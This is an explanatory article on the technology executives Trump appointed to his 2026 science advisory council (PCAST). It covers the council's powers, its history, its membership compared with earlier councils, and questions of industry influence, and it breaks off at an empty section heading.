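# Technology Executives on Trump's 2026 Science Advisory Council and the Question of Industry Influence

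## What is PCAST and what power does it have?

On 25 March 2026 President Donald Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of mostly outside advisers that each president sets up anew. Twelve are technology executives, founders or investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the other is a university physicist. The White House release, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), is dated 25 March, and Taylor (2026) reported it the next day in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, though some accounts date the announcement to 23 March or April.

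The council advises the president on science and technology policy. Its members are volunteers who keep their regular jobs, and they write reports and letters on subjects that have ranged from pandemic flu to forensic evidence in court. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) administers the council. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, co-chairs it with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In the March release, the White House said the new council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers. But Sacks emphasized competition in a post that Taylor quotes, writing that the council would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins—in artificial intelligence" and other advanced technologies.

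### From Roosevelt's board to the modern council

The White House traces the council to the Science Advisory Board that Franklin Roosevelt created in 1933, and its release claims that every president since has set up a similar committee, but the history has gaps. Harry Truman created a standing Science Advisory Committee in 1951, inside the office that handled defence mobilisation, to advise on military research. In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellites, Dwight Eisenhower moved that committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. He thought it gave his programme too little support, and one of its members had publicly opposed his plans for supersonic passenger aircraft.

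Ronald Reagan later had a smaller White House Science Council, which reported to his science adviser rather than to him. George H. W. Bush appointed the first council under the present name in 1990. *Trump restarts science and technology advisory council* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019) says that "most" other recent presidents before Bush had comparable bodies, a more cautious claim than the White House's.

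Nixon could get rid of his advisers because no act of Congress prevented it, and none prevents a president from doing so today. A president creates the council by executive order, picks its members and can dismiss them at will. He can also leave it empty, as Trump did in his first term until October 2019, more than two and a half years after taking office.

### Executive Order 14177

Trump signed the order that created the present council on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. The order opens with the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" for the United States in fields such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology (Federal Register, 2025). It aims to achieve this partly by "empowering entrepreneurs" and "unleashing private-sector creativity". *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, a White House fact sheet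 from the same month, says the council will champion "the elimination of bureaucratic barriers".

The council's brief therefore included a preference for lighter regulation 14 months before any technology executive joined it. If the council recommends fewer rules for AI, that alone will not show that its members steered it toward their own interests, because the president had already asked for something similar.

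The order caps the council at 24 members, including two federal officials who serve as co-chairs: the president's assistant for science and technology, and the special adviser for AI and crypto. All or nearly all of the others must come from outside the federal government and have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The March appointments left at most nine seats open. Kenny Evans, a science-policy specialist at Rice University, put the number at 11 in Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, apparently without counting the co-chairs toward the 24.

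Officials do not usually chair the council alone. George W. Bush's council had an outside co-chair, the businessman E. Floyd Kvamme, and Joe Biden's had two, the scientists Frances Arnold and Maria Zuber. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a Rice University study, is the fullest account of how the council works, drawing on its records from 1989 to 2023 and interviews with 19 former members. It treats a chair held by the science adviser alone as a sign of tighter government control and recommends at least one outside co-chair with equal authority. The 2025 order gives outside members at most two optional vice-chair posts. On paper, then, the White House runs the council, not the executives on it, but that distinction is less clear because one of the two officials who chair it is himself a technology investor.

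The council's duties are broad and mostly reactive. It must meet regularly, provide information and advice when the president or the co-chairs request it, and gather ideas from universities, companies, national laboratories, state governments and nonprofit groups. It also answers questions from the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal agencies coordinate their research.

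Two further duties come from Congress. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 requires an advisory committee on the government's computing research, and a 2003 law requires a similar panel on nanotechnology. George W. Bush gave both roles to the council in 2004 and 2005, and Trump's order keeps them there under the panels' separate names. According to *Public advocates, private advisors*, each role includes a review for Congress every two years. A council drawn largely from computing and internet companies must therefore now review federal computing research.

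Members are unpaid but receive travel expenses. The Department of Energy provides the council's funding and staff support. It took over the costs in fiscal year 2012, when Congress cut OSTP's budget by a third. Congressional leaders had condemned the office for holding talks with Chinese counterparts. Before the change, OSTP spent roughly $600,000 a year on the council, while the National Science Board and the Defense Science Board, two comparable bodies, each run on about $5 million.

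Because its budgets were small, PCAST has sometimes used private money to fund its work. Under Bill Clinton, council member David E. Shaw paid for a report on education technology that he chaired, and outside organisations largely funded two reports on ecology and biodiversity. The Rice researchers call these cases exceptions, but they are still relevant to the new council because, by Scientific American's count, at least nine of its 13 new members are billionaires.

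Members do get access to government information. Under the order, agencies must give the council scientific and technological information when the co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law allows. The co-chairs may also request security clearances for members so the council can advise on classified matters. Barack Obama's council had such clearances and held some of its closed sessions in secure rooms.

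Executive Order 14177 gave the council two years, until 23 January 2027, unless the president extended it. Trump did so in September 2025 with Executive Order 14354, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which continues 22 committees until 30 September 2027. He can extend the council again or end it sooner.

### How a report is made

The White House decides which topics PCAST reports on. Members can propose topics and volunteer to lead the work, but in past councils the science adviser approved the choice after consulting the president, the chief of staff and other senior aides. Obama's council prepared a list of possible studies for its first meeting with him, and he marked pandemics and faster vaccine development as priorities.

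A subcommittee or working group then takes over. *Public advocates, private advisors* says such a group typically has about ten people from outside government and at least one council member as chair or co-chair. Most of the debate happens privately within this group. Its papers stay unpublished, and the rules that open the full council's meetings to the public do not apply to it in the same way.

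Staff do much of the writing. The council has one or two executive directors and borrows researchers from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, or from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientific American goes further than the Rice study and reports that the institute's staff largely prepare the reports. Leading a study has taken tens of hours a week, and some academics on Obama's council asked their universities to reduce their other duties to make time for it. The heads of Nvidia and Meta seem unlikely to free up that much time, so the staff and co-chairs may well do more of the work on this council than they used to.

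PCAST often circulates drafts within the government before making them final. D. Allan Bromley, who chaired the first council under George H. W. Bush, sent drafts to cabinet members for comment. Former members interviewed for the Rice study describe this as a way to "socialize" recommendations, which means finding out how officials will react and building support before publication. Federal law forbids officials to interfere with an advisory committee's findings, but the final report will seldom surprise officials whom the council has already consulted.

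The full council then takes up the draft for approval, normally in a public session. The discussion can be short only because the subcommittee has settled most of the questions beforehand. PCAST's *Agenda November 1, 2024* (2024) gives Biden's council half an hour, from 9:40 to 10:10, for "Discussion and Consideration for Approval" of a letter to the president on the value of federal research, followed by a report on the government's computing research programme. PCAST's *November 1, 2024 Meeting Minutes* (2025) list 27 participating members, including Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, whom Trump has since appointed to his own council.

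Once the members approve the document, it goes to the president as a report or a shorter letter. It can arrive too late to influence him. According to its archived list of documents, Biden's PCAST sent him a letter on the future of American science and a report on the social sciences on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office.

### What the council cannot do

The council can make recommendations, but it cannot write regulations, spend public money on a programme, grant licences or bind any official to its view. Under the U.S. Code, federal advisory committees may only advise unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and only the president or another federal officer can decide how to act on their recommendations. Executive Order 14177 gives this council no additional power. The president may delegate the evaluation of its public recommendations, though the Code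 also calls for a report on the government's response within a year.

The council's advice can still influence policy. In 2015 Obama's council published a report on hearing technology, and the Rice researchers credit it with the change that later allowed Americans to buy hearing aids over the counter. The council itself carried out none of the steps that followed. Congress passed a law in 2017 that ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to create a category of non-prescription hearing aids. The agency proposed a rule in October 2021, received more than 1,000 public comments and issued the final version, *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022), in August 2022. The agency's summary cites the 2017 law as its mandate, so the link to the council rests on the Rice researchers' account.

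The clearest example of a president overriding his science advisers involves the council's Cold War predecessor, the President's Science Advisory Committee. It advised John F. Kennedy against a crewed Moon landing because of the cost. Kennedy rejected the recommendation and set out to land an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. The committee could not vote on the decision or appeal it.

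The council's influence depends heavily on whether the president wants its advice. Obama often attended its meetings, and over eight years his council produced 36 reports and letters with 440 recommendations. Trump never met with his first-term council, which produced three reports. The Rice study *Public advocates, private advisors* distinguishes an "instrumental" role, in which the council supplies advice that officials can act on, from a "symbolic" one, in which eminent members lend public support to the White House's existing decisions and priorities. It finds both roles in every council since 1990. Even a president who neglects the council gets much of the symbolic benefit on the day he announces the names. The instrumental benefit requires meetings, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) listed the present council's first meeting as still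 to come, more than seven months after the appointments.

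## Who was appointed in 2026, and who was left out?

The 13 people Trump appointed in March 2026 work in a fairly narrow set of fields, nearly all of them in computing, chips, venture capital, cryptocurrency or nuclear energy. The table gives each member's field, education and position at the time. The positions mostly follow the list that Taylor published.

| Member | Position in March 2026 | Field | Training |
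| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder and general partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google, former president of its parent company Alphabet | Internet search and AI | Master's degree in computer science |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former chief executive, Oracle | Business software and cloud computing | Degrees in business and law |
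| Michael Dell | Founder and chief executive, Dell Technologies | Computers and servers | Left university without a degree |
| Jacob DeWitte | Co-founder and chief executive, Oklo | Nuclear fission | Doctorate in nuclear engineering |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of Coinbase, chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up | Cryptocurrency and neurotechnology | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
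| Larry Ellison | Co-founder and executive chairman, Oracle | Business software and cloud computing | Left university without a degree |
| David Friedberg | Investor, former chief executive of The Climate Corporation | Agricultural technology | Bachelor's degree in astrophysics |
| Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive, Nvidia | AI chips | Master's degree in electrical engineering |
| John Martinis | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Quantum physics | Doctorate in physics |
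| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Nuclear fusion | Doctorate in applied plasma physics |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Computer chips | Doctorate in electrical engineering |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive, Meta | Social media and AI | Left university without a degree |

Oracle has two seats, more than any other company. Huang and Su run competing chipmakers. Catz and Su are the only women (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). Only Su and Dell had sat on the council before.

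Scientific American counted one scientist on the council, and Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) noted an "almost complete absence of scientists". Both descriptions are fair if a scientist is someone who does research for a living. Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for observing quantum effects in systems much larger than single atoms, is the only member who clearly fits that definition.

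The group does, however, have more scientific training than the headlines suggest. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all earned doctorates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bringing the number of members with a research doctorate to at least four. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The members therefore have technical knowledge, at least in computing and nuclear energy, but the roster is unusual because nearly everyone on it applies that knowledge in business.

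### The co-chairs

Kratsios chairs the council as the president's assistant for science and technology, and also runs OSTP. He was previously chief financial officer of an investment company. He and Sacks are former associates of the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, according to R&D World's *How one corner of Silicon Valley captured Trump's science and tech council*.

Sacks's position is less clear. Executive Order 14177 makes the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto the other co-chair, and Sacks held that post during the first year of Trump's second term. He was a special government employee, someone who works for the government part-time or temporarily under most, but not all, of the federal ethics rules. Such employees may work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. In a video on Dailymotion, an interviewer asked Sacks whether the council was now his main job in the administration. He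 said yes, described the adviser's role in the past tense and said of the 130 days, "We've now used up that time."

Other accounts of Sacks's status conflict. The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* said he "most recently served" as the administration's AI and crypto czar, and R&D World called him the "outgoing" czar. But in *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, an unnamed senior adviser to the president told Fox Business that Sacks would keep the role, saying, "David will always be his crypto and AI czar." That sounds more like praise than a description of a formal appointment. Sacks's own account is better evidence, and it indicates that he left the post in March 2026.

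If he did, the order no longer gives him a chair automatically. The White House release calls him co-chair but gives no other title or legal basis. He most likely serves because the president chose him, as the other outside members do. Trump can arrange that, since he wrote the order and can change it.

Sacks's status affects how much control the government has over the council and which ethics rules apply to him. If he is now a private investor who advises the president part-time, only one of the chairs is a full-time official, and someone from the technology industry has half the control over the council's agenda.

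### The stated focus and the reasons for the choices

In his own post, Kratsios repeated the White House's stated focus on American workers and added a second aim, "how to best ensure the U.S. continues to lead". In the interview, Sacks said he expected recommendations on AI and its effects on the economy, jobs and national security. He also named advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and nuclear power.

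The roster fits Sacks's list much better than it fits the official theme. Huang and Su know semiconductors, Martinis knows quantum computing, and DeWitte and Mumgaard run nuclear companies. Nobody on the council has made a career in labour economics, trade unions or workforce training. Several members employ tens of thousands of people, so they know something about how companies adopt new technology, but only from the employer's side.

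Sacks also said the council would want to "push forward the president's AI framework", which the White House had released the week before. Fox Business describes the framework as an attempt to create a consistent national standard for AI development. Sacks, a co-chair, had therefore named a policy for the council to support months before its first meeting. If the council endorses the framework, that will be weak evidence that its members changed the president's mind.

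The White House explained Trump's choice of these 13 people only with general praise. Its release calls them the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology", and Kratsios wrote of "America's brightest minds". MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes a post in which Sacks called them "Thirteen of the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology". None of these statements explains why one executive got a seat and a comparable one did not. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment from *Nature*, whose report Scientific American republished.

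Outsiders have suggested two explanations. Kenny Evans, the science-policy specialist at Rice University, told *Nature* that the council's membership has historically reflected each president's priorities, and that this one has "expertise narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion". The administration's plans support this explanation. AI and quantum information are the first two entries on its list of research priorities, and it aims to quadruple the country's commercial nuclear power by 2050. These priorities explain which fields are represented, but not why these individuals were chosen, because each field has many other qualified people.

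R&D World emphasizes personal connections. Friedberg, for example, co-hosts the "All In" podcast with Sacks. The connection may well have helped him, but there is no public evidence that Sacks chose him or that the podcast was the reason for his appointment.

### The absences

Goldman described three absences as notable: Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; and anyone from Microsoft. The roster also includes nobody from Amazon, Apple or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

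These gaps matter for industry influence because the missing companies compete with the ones that have seats. Among the developers of leading AI models, Google has a co-founder on the council and Meta has its chief executive, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no one. Oracle has two seats, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both have much larger cloud businesses, have none. The 12 business members therefore do not represent the whole industry, and if they steered the council's advice toward their own interests, it could favour some technology companies over others.

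The White House gave no reason for any of these absences in its announcement, and neither Goldman nor R&D World reports one. The explanations that come to mind are guesses, and some of them fit the facts poorly:

- **A political grudge.** Musk led the administration's cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency, and then quarrelled publicly with Trump in 2025. But a quarrel with Trump did not rule out a seat. In August 2024 Trump accused Zuckerberg of having plotted against him in the 2020 election and raised the prospect of life in prison, as R&D World recalls, and Zuckerberg is now a member. Trump also gave Musk the National Medal of Science in October 2026, alongside Brin, Huang and Su, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026). The medal can't show how the two men stood in March, but it does suggest that any break was temporary.
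- **A lack of financial support for the president.** This works badly for Altman, who personally donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration.
- **A refusal, or a later appointment.** Some of the absent executives may have turned down an invitation, or the White House may have planned to add them afterwards. Either is possible, and nothing public confirms it for anyone.

The other conspicuous gap is in the life sciences. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that the council has no biologist. It also has no physician. The members closest to the field are Ehrsam, who has a neurotechnology start-up, and Friedberg, who has a background in agricultural technology. Evans's account of the president's priorities is a reasonable explanation for this gap, though the White House has not confirmed it.

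A council without doctors or biologists can still write about medicine with help from outside experts. But a health study would have no obvious advocate among the members, while a study of chips or nuclear power would have at least two.

### Open seats and changes since March

The March appointments left nine seats open, because the cap of 24 includes the two co-chairs as well as the 13 appointees. The Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* supports that reading of the order. Ars Technica also counted nine vacancies, while Evans gave the number as 11.

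If Trump gave all nine open seats to university scientists, the council would have ten of them, including Martinis, and 12 technology executives, founders and investors. The two groups would be level at 12 each only if 11 seats were open. The business members will therefore outnumber the university scientists however Trump fills the vacancies, unless some present members leave.

Sacks's status is unclear. If Trump appointed someone else as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto while Sacks stayed on the council, the order would seem to entitle the new adviser to a seat as well, leaving only eight for others.

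In March the White House promised more members "in the near future". It does not appear to have named any by early December 2026, and there is no public sign that any of the original 13 has left. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), OSTP's page about the council, is dated 26 October 2026 and still says that Trump appointed "the first members". That wording fits an unchanged roster, but it would also be accurate if others had joined since.

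Only Huang's brief departure from Nvidia might have changed the membership. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, effective immediately, and Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over as interim head, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November. By then, the government had assured the board that his return posed no national security risk, and Trump had personally intervened on his behalf, according to McKenzie's *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (2026).

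Huang seems to have kept his council seat throughout. The order asks for distinguished people from outside the federal government but does not require them to hold a particular job, and Catz and Friedberg both joined as former chief executives. Huang would have lost the seat only if he had resigned from the council or the president had dismissed him, and there is no report of either. It would also have been odd for Trump to remove Huang from an unpaid advisory post while helping him return to Nvidia.

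However, the seat may be less useful to Huang for now. His security clearance ended when he resigned from Nvidia, and three sources told CBS News, in *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026), that the government had not restored it by 4 December. Without a clearance, he can join the council's ordinary discussions but not its classified work, which could include advice on advanced chips and national security.

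## How does the membership compare with earlier councils?

Presidents of both parties have put business leaders on the council, but from 2001 until the current council, they always served alongside a substantial group of academics. According to *Nature*'s count, which Scientific American republished, academic researchers made up 7 of 13 members (54%) in Trump's first term and 19 of 28 (68%) under Biden, compared with 1 of 13 (about 8%) now.

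The table extends the comparison back to George W. Bush. Rows marked "recount" sort members by the posts they held at the time and leave out all chairs. Academics are people who worked at a university or had retired from one, including presidents and deans. Company members include retired executives and investors. Former officials and the heads of foundations, think tanks and trade associations are in neither column. The months are counted from the inauguration until the first members other than chairs were named.

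| Council | Count | Members | Academics | From companies | Sitting company chief executives | Months to first members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bush, December 2001 | Recount | 22 | 7 | About 10 | At least 3 | 11 |
| Bush, added in February 2006 | Recount | 14 | 5 | 7 | 6 | – |
| Obama, April 2009 | Recount | 17 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Trump, first term | *Nature* | 13 | 7 | 6 | Not given | 33 |
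| Trump, first term | AIP | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 33 |
| Biden, whole term | *Nature* | 28 | 19 | 9, including government | Not given | 8 |
| Biden, April 2024 | Recount | 25 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Trump, March 2026 | Recount | 13 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Bush's council is the closest precedent for the 2026 council. About a third of his first members were academics, less than half the share under Obama or Biden. The share on the 2026 council is far lower still.

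Trump named members sooner in this term than in his first, but later than the other presidents did in theirs. Some of those presidents also chose chairs well before the other members. Bush named an outside co-chair in March 2001, nine months before the White House listed his first 22 members, and Biden named two co-chairs five days before he took office.

### Why the published counts differ

*Nature* counted 7 academics among the 13 members of Trump's first-term council, while Taylor, writing for AIP, counted 8 among 15. *Nature* excluded the chair, Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist who had come to OSTP from the University of Oklahoma. Taylor counted everyone who served, so Droegemeier is most likely the eighth academic. The other additional member in Taylor's count came from a company and may have served for only part of the term. Academics made up just over half of the council by either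 count.

Two sources give a figure of 28 for Biden's council, but they count different groups. *Nature* counted 28 members, excluding the chairs. The minutes of the April 2024 meeting, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list 28 people, including three co-chairs.

*Nature* probably counted everyone who had ever been an ordinary member. Biden announced 27 of them in September 2021, and Dennis Assanis, president of the University of Delaware, joined later, which makes 28. By April 2024, Marvin Adams had taken a government job, Ash Carter had died and Penny Pritzker had left. That left 25 ordinary members, and the three co-chairs bring the list back up to 28.

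The April 2024 list also works as an example of the counting rule. Without the co-chairs Frances Arnold, Arati Prabhakar and Maria Zuber, 25 names remain. An official PCAST roster gives their posts:

- **Academics (16):** Arvizu, Assanis, Cooper, Dabiri, Fung, Goldsmith, Greene, Hammond, Levin, Pacala, Perlmutter, Press, Richeson, Sato, Tao and Woteki.
- **Companies (6):** Banovetz of 3M, Dally of Nvidia, Horvitz of Microsoft, Kiani of the medical device maker Masimo, Su of AMD and Venables of Google Cloud.
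- **Neither (3):** Colón, who worked at a think tank, Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Sullivan, a former astronaut and government scientist.

Academics therefore made up 64% of the council in April 2024, slightly less than *Nature*'s figure of 68%. A few members fit more than one group. Vicki Sato, for instance, was a retired Harvard professor who had also been president of a drug company. Counting her as a company member would lower the academic share to 60%. Counting the two outside co-chairs, both professors, as members would instead raise it to 67%. Any reasonable count gives Biden's council a far larger share of academics than the present one.

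*Nature* also reports that every council since 2001, except Trump's two, had at least ten academic researchers. For Bush's council, this seems to be true only after he enlarged it. His first 22 members included about seven academics, most of them university presidents, such as Charles Vest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News' *Bush names Vest to advisory post* describes most of the group as "academics or executives of high-tech firms", which is accurate but doesn't show how many were executives. The five academics who joined in 2006 would have brought the number of academics above ten.

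A council's first appointments can also be a misleading guide to its final makeup. In October 2019 Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that six of the first seven members of Trump's council came from industry. John Holdren, who had been Obama's science adviser, complained of "minimal representation from academia" and hoped that later appointments would correct it. Those appointments gave academics a majority.

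The same could happen again, but only in part. In 2019 the White House had said that nine more appointees, including several academics, were awaiting clearance. It gave no such indication in March 2026. Even if academics filled all nine open seats, their share would rise only to 45%, still less than in Trump's first term.

### Executives on earlier councils

The jobs held by industry members have also changed. Taylor writes that earlier industry members were usually technical leaders, such as chief technology officers and heads of research, rather than chief executives. In Trump's first term, five of the seven company members were technical leaders, including the director of IBM Research and the chief technology officers of Dow Chemical and Bank of America. The other two were chief executives, one of whom was H. Fisk Johnson of the household products company S. C. Johnson.

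Biden's council followed the same pattern. Of its six company members in April 2024, four had technical or scientific jobs and two, Su and Joe Kiani, were chief executives. Under Obama, Eric Schmidt of Google was the only sitting company chief executive among the original members, based on the jobs listed in the White House's *President Obama Announces Members of Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2009). The others from business were Craig Mundie, who led research and strategy at Microsoft; David E. Shaw, a hedge fund founder who was by then chief scientist of his own research company; and Maxine Savitz, a retired Honeywell manager.

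The 2006 appointments contradict Taylor's claim that the pattern also held under Bush. Nextgov's *Bush names 14 new PCAST members* (2006) lists the chief executives of BellSouth, Duke Energy, AMD, VeriSign and the data storage company EMC, along with the head of a Honeywell division. Of the seven new members from companies, only Tadataka Yamada of GlaxoSmithKline ran research. The council already included Michael Dell, the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and the Microsoft executive Robert Herbold.

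Chief executives served on councils before Bush's, too. Clinton's members included Norman Augustine, who then ran the arms and aerospace company Martin Marietta, according to the White House's *The President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology*.

Earlier councils also included technology billionaires and chief executives whose companies depended on government decisions, but this is the first on which people at the top of companies hold nearly all the seats. Seven of the 13 members were sitting chief executives when Trump appointed them. The other five from business were founders, investors or senior figures who had once run a company. None of the 12 business members is mainly a head of research, although Larry Ellison is Oracle's chief technology officer as well as its executive chairman.

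The change is easier to see in companies that have had seats under several presidents. Nvidia's member under Biden was William Dally, its chief scientist, and now it is Jensen Huang, its chief executive. Google had Schmidt under Obama, then the head of security for its cloud business under Biden, and now has its co-founder Sergey Brin. AMD has had its chief executive on the council under Bush, Biden and Trump, though Su, who holds the job now, is also a noted chip engineer. Microsoft had a current or former executive on the councils of Bush, Obama and Biden but has nobody on this one.

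Earlier members from companies also had commercial interests. Dally worked for Nvidia and Eric Horvitz for Microsoft, both of which stood to gain from federal spending on AI. But a chief scientist's main job is research, while a chief executive is responsible for sales, regulation and relations with the government. A chief executive can therefore tell the president more about how a policy would affect the business, and has more reason to argue for policies that favor it.

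David Sacks is the second investor with political ties to the president to help lead the council. The first, Bush's outside co-chair Floyd Kvamme, was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Physics Today's *Bush Appoints Venture Capitalist as Technology Adviser* (2001) calls him "a Republican activist" who sat on the boards of seven high-tech companies. He had set up a 400-member technology council to advise Bush's presidential campaign, according to AIP's *President Bush Nominates PCAST Co-Chair; Discusses S&T, Budget, Education* (2001). Kvamme shared the chair with John Marburger, a physicist who had directed a national laboratory, whereas Sacks shares it with Michael Kratsios, who came from an investment company.

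### The range of fields

Biden's council covered a much wider range of sciences. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) listed expertise ranging from astrophysics and agriculture to neuroscience and cybersecurity, and said that 20 of the 30 members, co-chairs included, belonged to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine. The National Academies identified three of the 13 new members of Trump's council as members of its engineering academy.

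The membership was as broad as advertised, with physicians, an immunologist, an ecologist, an atmospheric scientist, a nutrition scientist and a mathematician, as well as chip and software specialists. Obama's original council was smaller but similarly broad, and included a plant geneticist, a geologist and a specialist in the care of older patients.

The social sciences have lost the most representation since Biden's council, which included an economist, Jonathan Levin, and a social psychologist, Jennifer Richeson. *Trump Announces New Members to PCAST*, from COSSA, an association of social science organisations, notes that none of the 2026 appointees has experience in social or behavioural science. *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from the behavioural science federation FABBS, points out that Biden's council held a public session for researchers in these fields in 2023 and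 later wrote a report on using their findings in government. Both organisations exist to promote these disciplines, so their disappointment is predictable, but the roster supports their complaint.

The 2026 council may well be stronger than Biden's on how to get a reactor or a chip to market, but it would be much weaker on a pandemic, a drought or a failing school system. Its members include the heads of a fission company and a fusion company, as well as people who have built businesses in cryptocurrency and venture capital. Biden's council had one nuclear engineer, Adams, who worked largely on weapons and security and left in 2022.

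### How Biden's council handled AI

Biden's council spent the morning of 19 May 2023 on AI. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), record two sessions, one on AI in science and the other on its effects on society. Six invited speakers gave presentations and took questions but had no part in approving the council's advice.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, a company program that had by then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, presented a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing ones. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford also talked about AI's promise, but warned that it could amplify human bias and noted that industry was increasingly dominating research and hiring.

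The second session was more critical. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued that office software and industrial robots had held down wages by replacing workers' tasks without creating new ones for them, and he feared that AI would do the same. He partly blamed the power of large technology companies and said that changing course would take "a significant regulatory shock". Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago called for better ways to judge when a language model is failing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell described an experiment in which she and her colleagues sent AI-written letters to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators to see whether a fake campaign could pass for public opinion, but few recipients replied.

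In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the council for a report on how AI could help research address major global problems. A working group led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene wrote it, and the full council took up the result, *Supercharging Research*, on 23 April 2024. It made five recommendations:

- share basic AI resources widely, starting with full funding from Congress for the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and data
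- open more federal data to approved researchers, with safeguards
- fund AI research that joins universities, companies, national laboratories and agencies
- adopt principles of responsible use at every stage of research
- try out new ways of working AI into the scientific process

Some of this echoes the May session, where Tao's examples included AlphaFold and faster weather forecasting, and Li described her campaign for a national AI research effort. But the council had discussed AI and research with Biden before then, and the White House set the report's topic, so the speakers may have influenced the report's details more than its direction.

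Acemoglu's forceful argument about workers and corporate power had less effect. The council wrote about laboratories because the president had asked it to. Tao explained that the executive order had assigned the effects of AI on jobs, education and national security to other agencies and groups.

Besides the invited speakers from Google DeepMind and Nvidia, the council itself had members from Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud. At the April 2024 meeting Dally said it was critical to fund the National AI Research Resource immediately, and Nvidia makes the kind of chips it would need. But the working group wanted open models partly to avoid "dependence on a few private technology companies", which those companies are unlikely to have asked for. The academics outnumbered the company members by more than two to one, and two academics led the work. On the present council, at least seven of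 the 13 members come from companies that sell AI, chips, servers or cloud computing, and the only academic is a quantum physicist.

### Do presidents simply choose people who fit their priorities?

If Kenny Evans is right that membership has always reflected each president's priorities, then Trump chose the 2026 members the same way earlier presidents did, but with unusual preferences, and the roster is not a sign that the technology industry has captured the council.

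Earlier presidents' choice of fields supports him. Bush added several computing executives in 2006 after asking the council to review federal computing research, and OSTP's *President Appoints 14 New Members to PCAST* (2006) links the expansion to that review. Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber's *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021) reports that Biden asked his advisers about the lessons of the pandemic and about climate change. He appointed physicians and climate scientists.

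The balance between business and universities also follows the president's party. Academics made up roughly 70% of the council under Obama and Biden, but 32% of Bush's first members and 54% in Trump's first term. *Google's Schmidt, Microsoft's Mundie To Advise Obama On Technology* (Tartakoff, 2009) called Bush's council "heavy with businesspeople", and *Biden announces new cadre of outside science advisers* (Brugger, 2021) reported that Biden was replacing some industry executives with scientists. Five presidential terms with new councils are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a Republican president would have appointed more executives than Biden in any case.

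Priorities can't explain the size of the latest change, though, with academics falling from 54% of Trump's first-term council to 8% of his new one. His interests were much the same in his first term, when he also cared about AI and quantum computing and appointed academics who worked on them. That council included Birgitta Whaley, who ran a quantum computing centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.

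Political loyalty probably explains some of the choices, as it did before. Schmidt had campaigned for Obama, and Mundie had also supported him, according to Tartakoff. But Obama gave 12 of the 17 ordinary seats on his council to academics, so he could reward friendly executives without leaving out scientists.

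## What do the members stand to gain or lose from AI policy?

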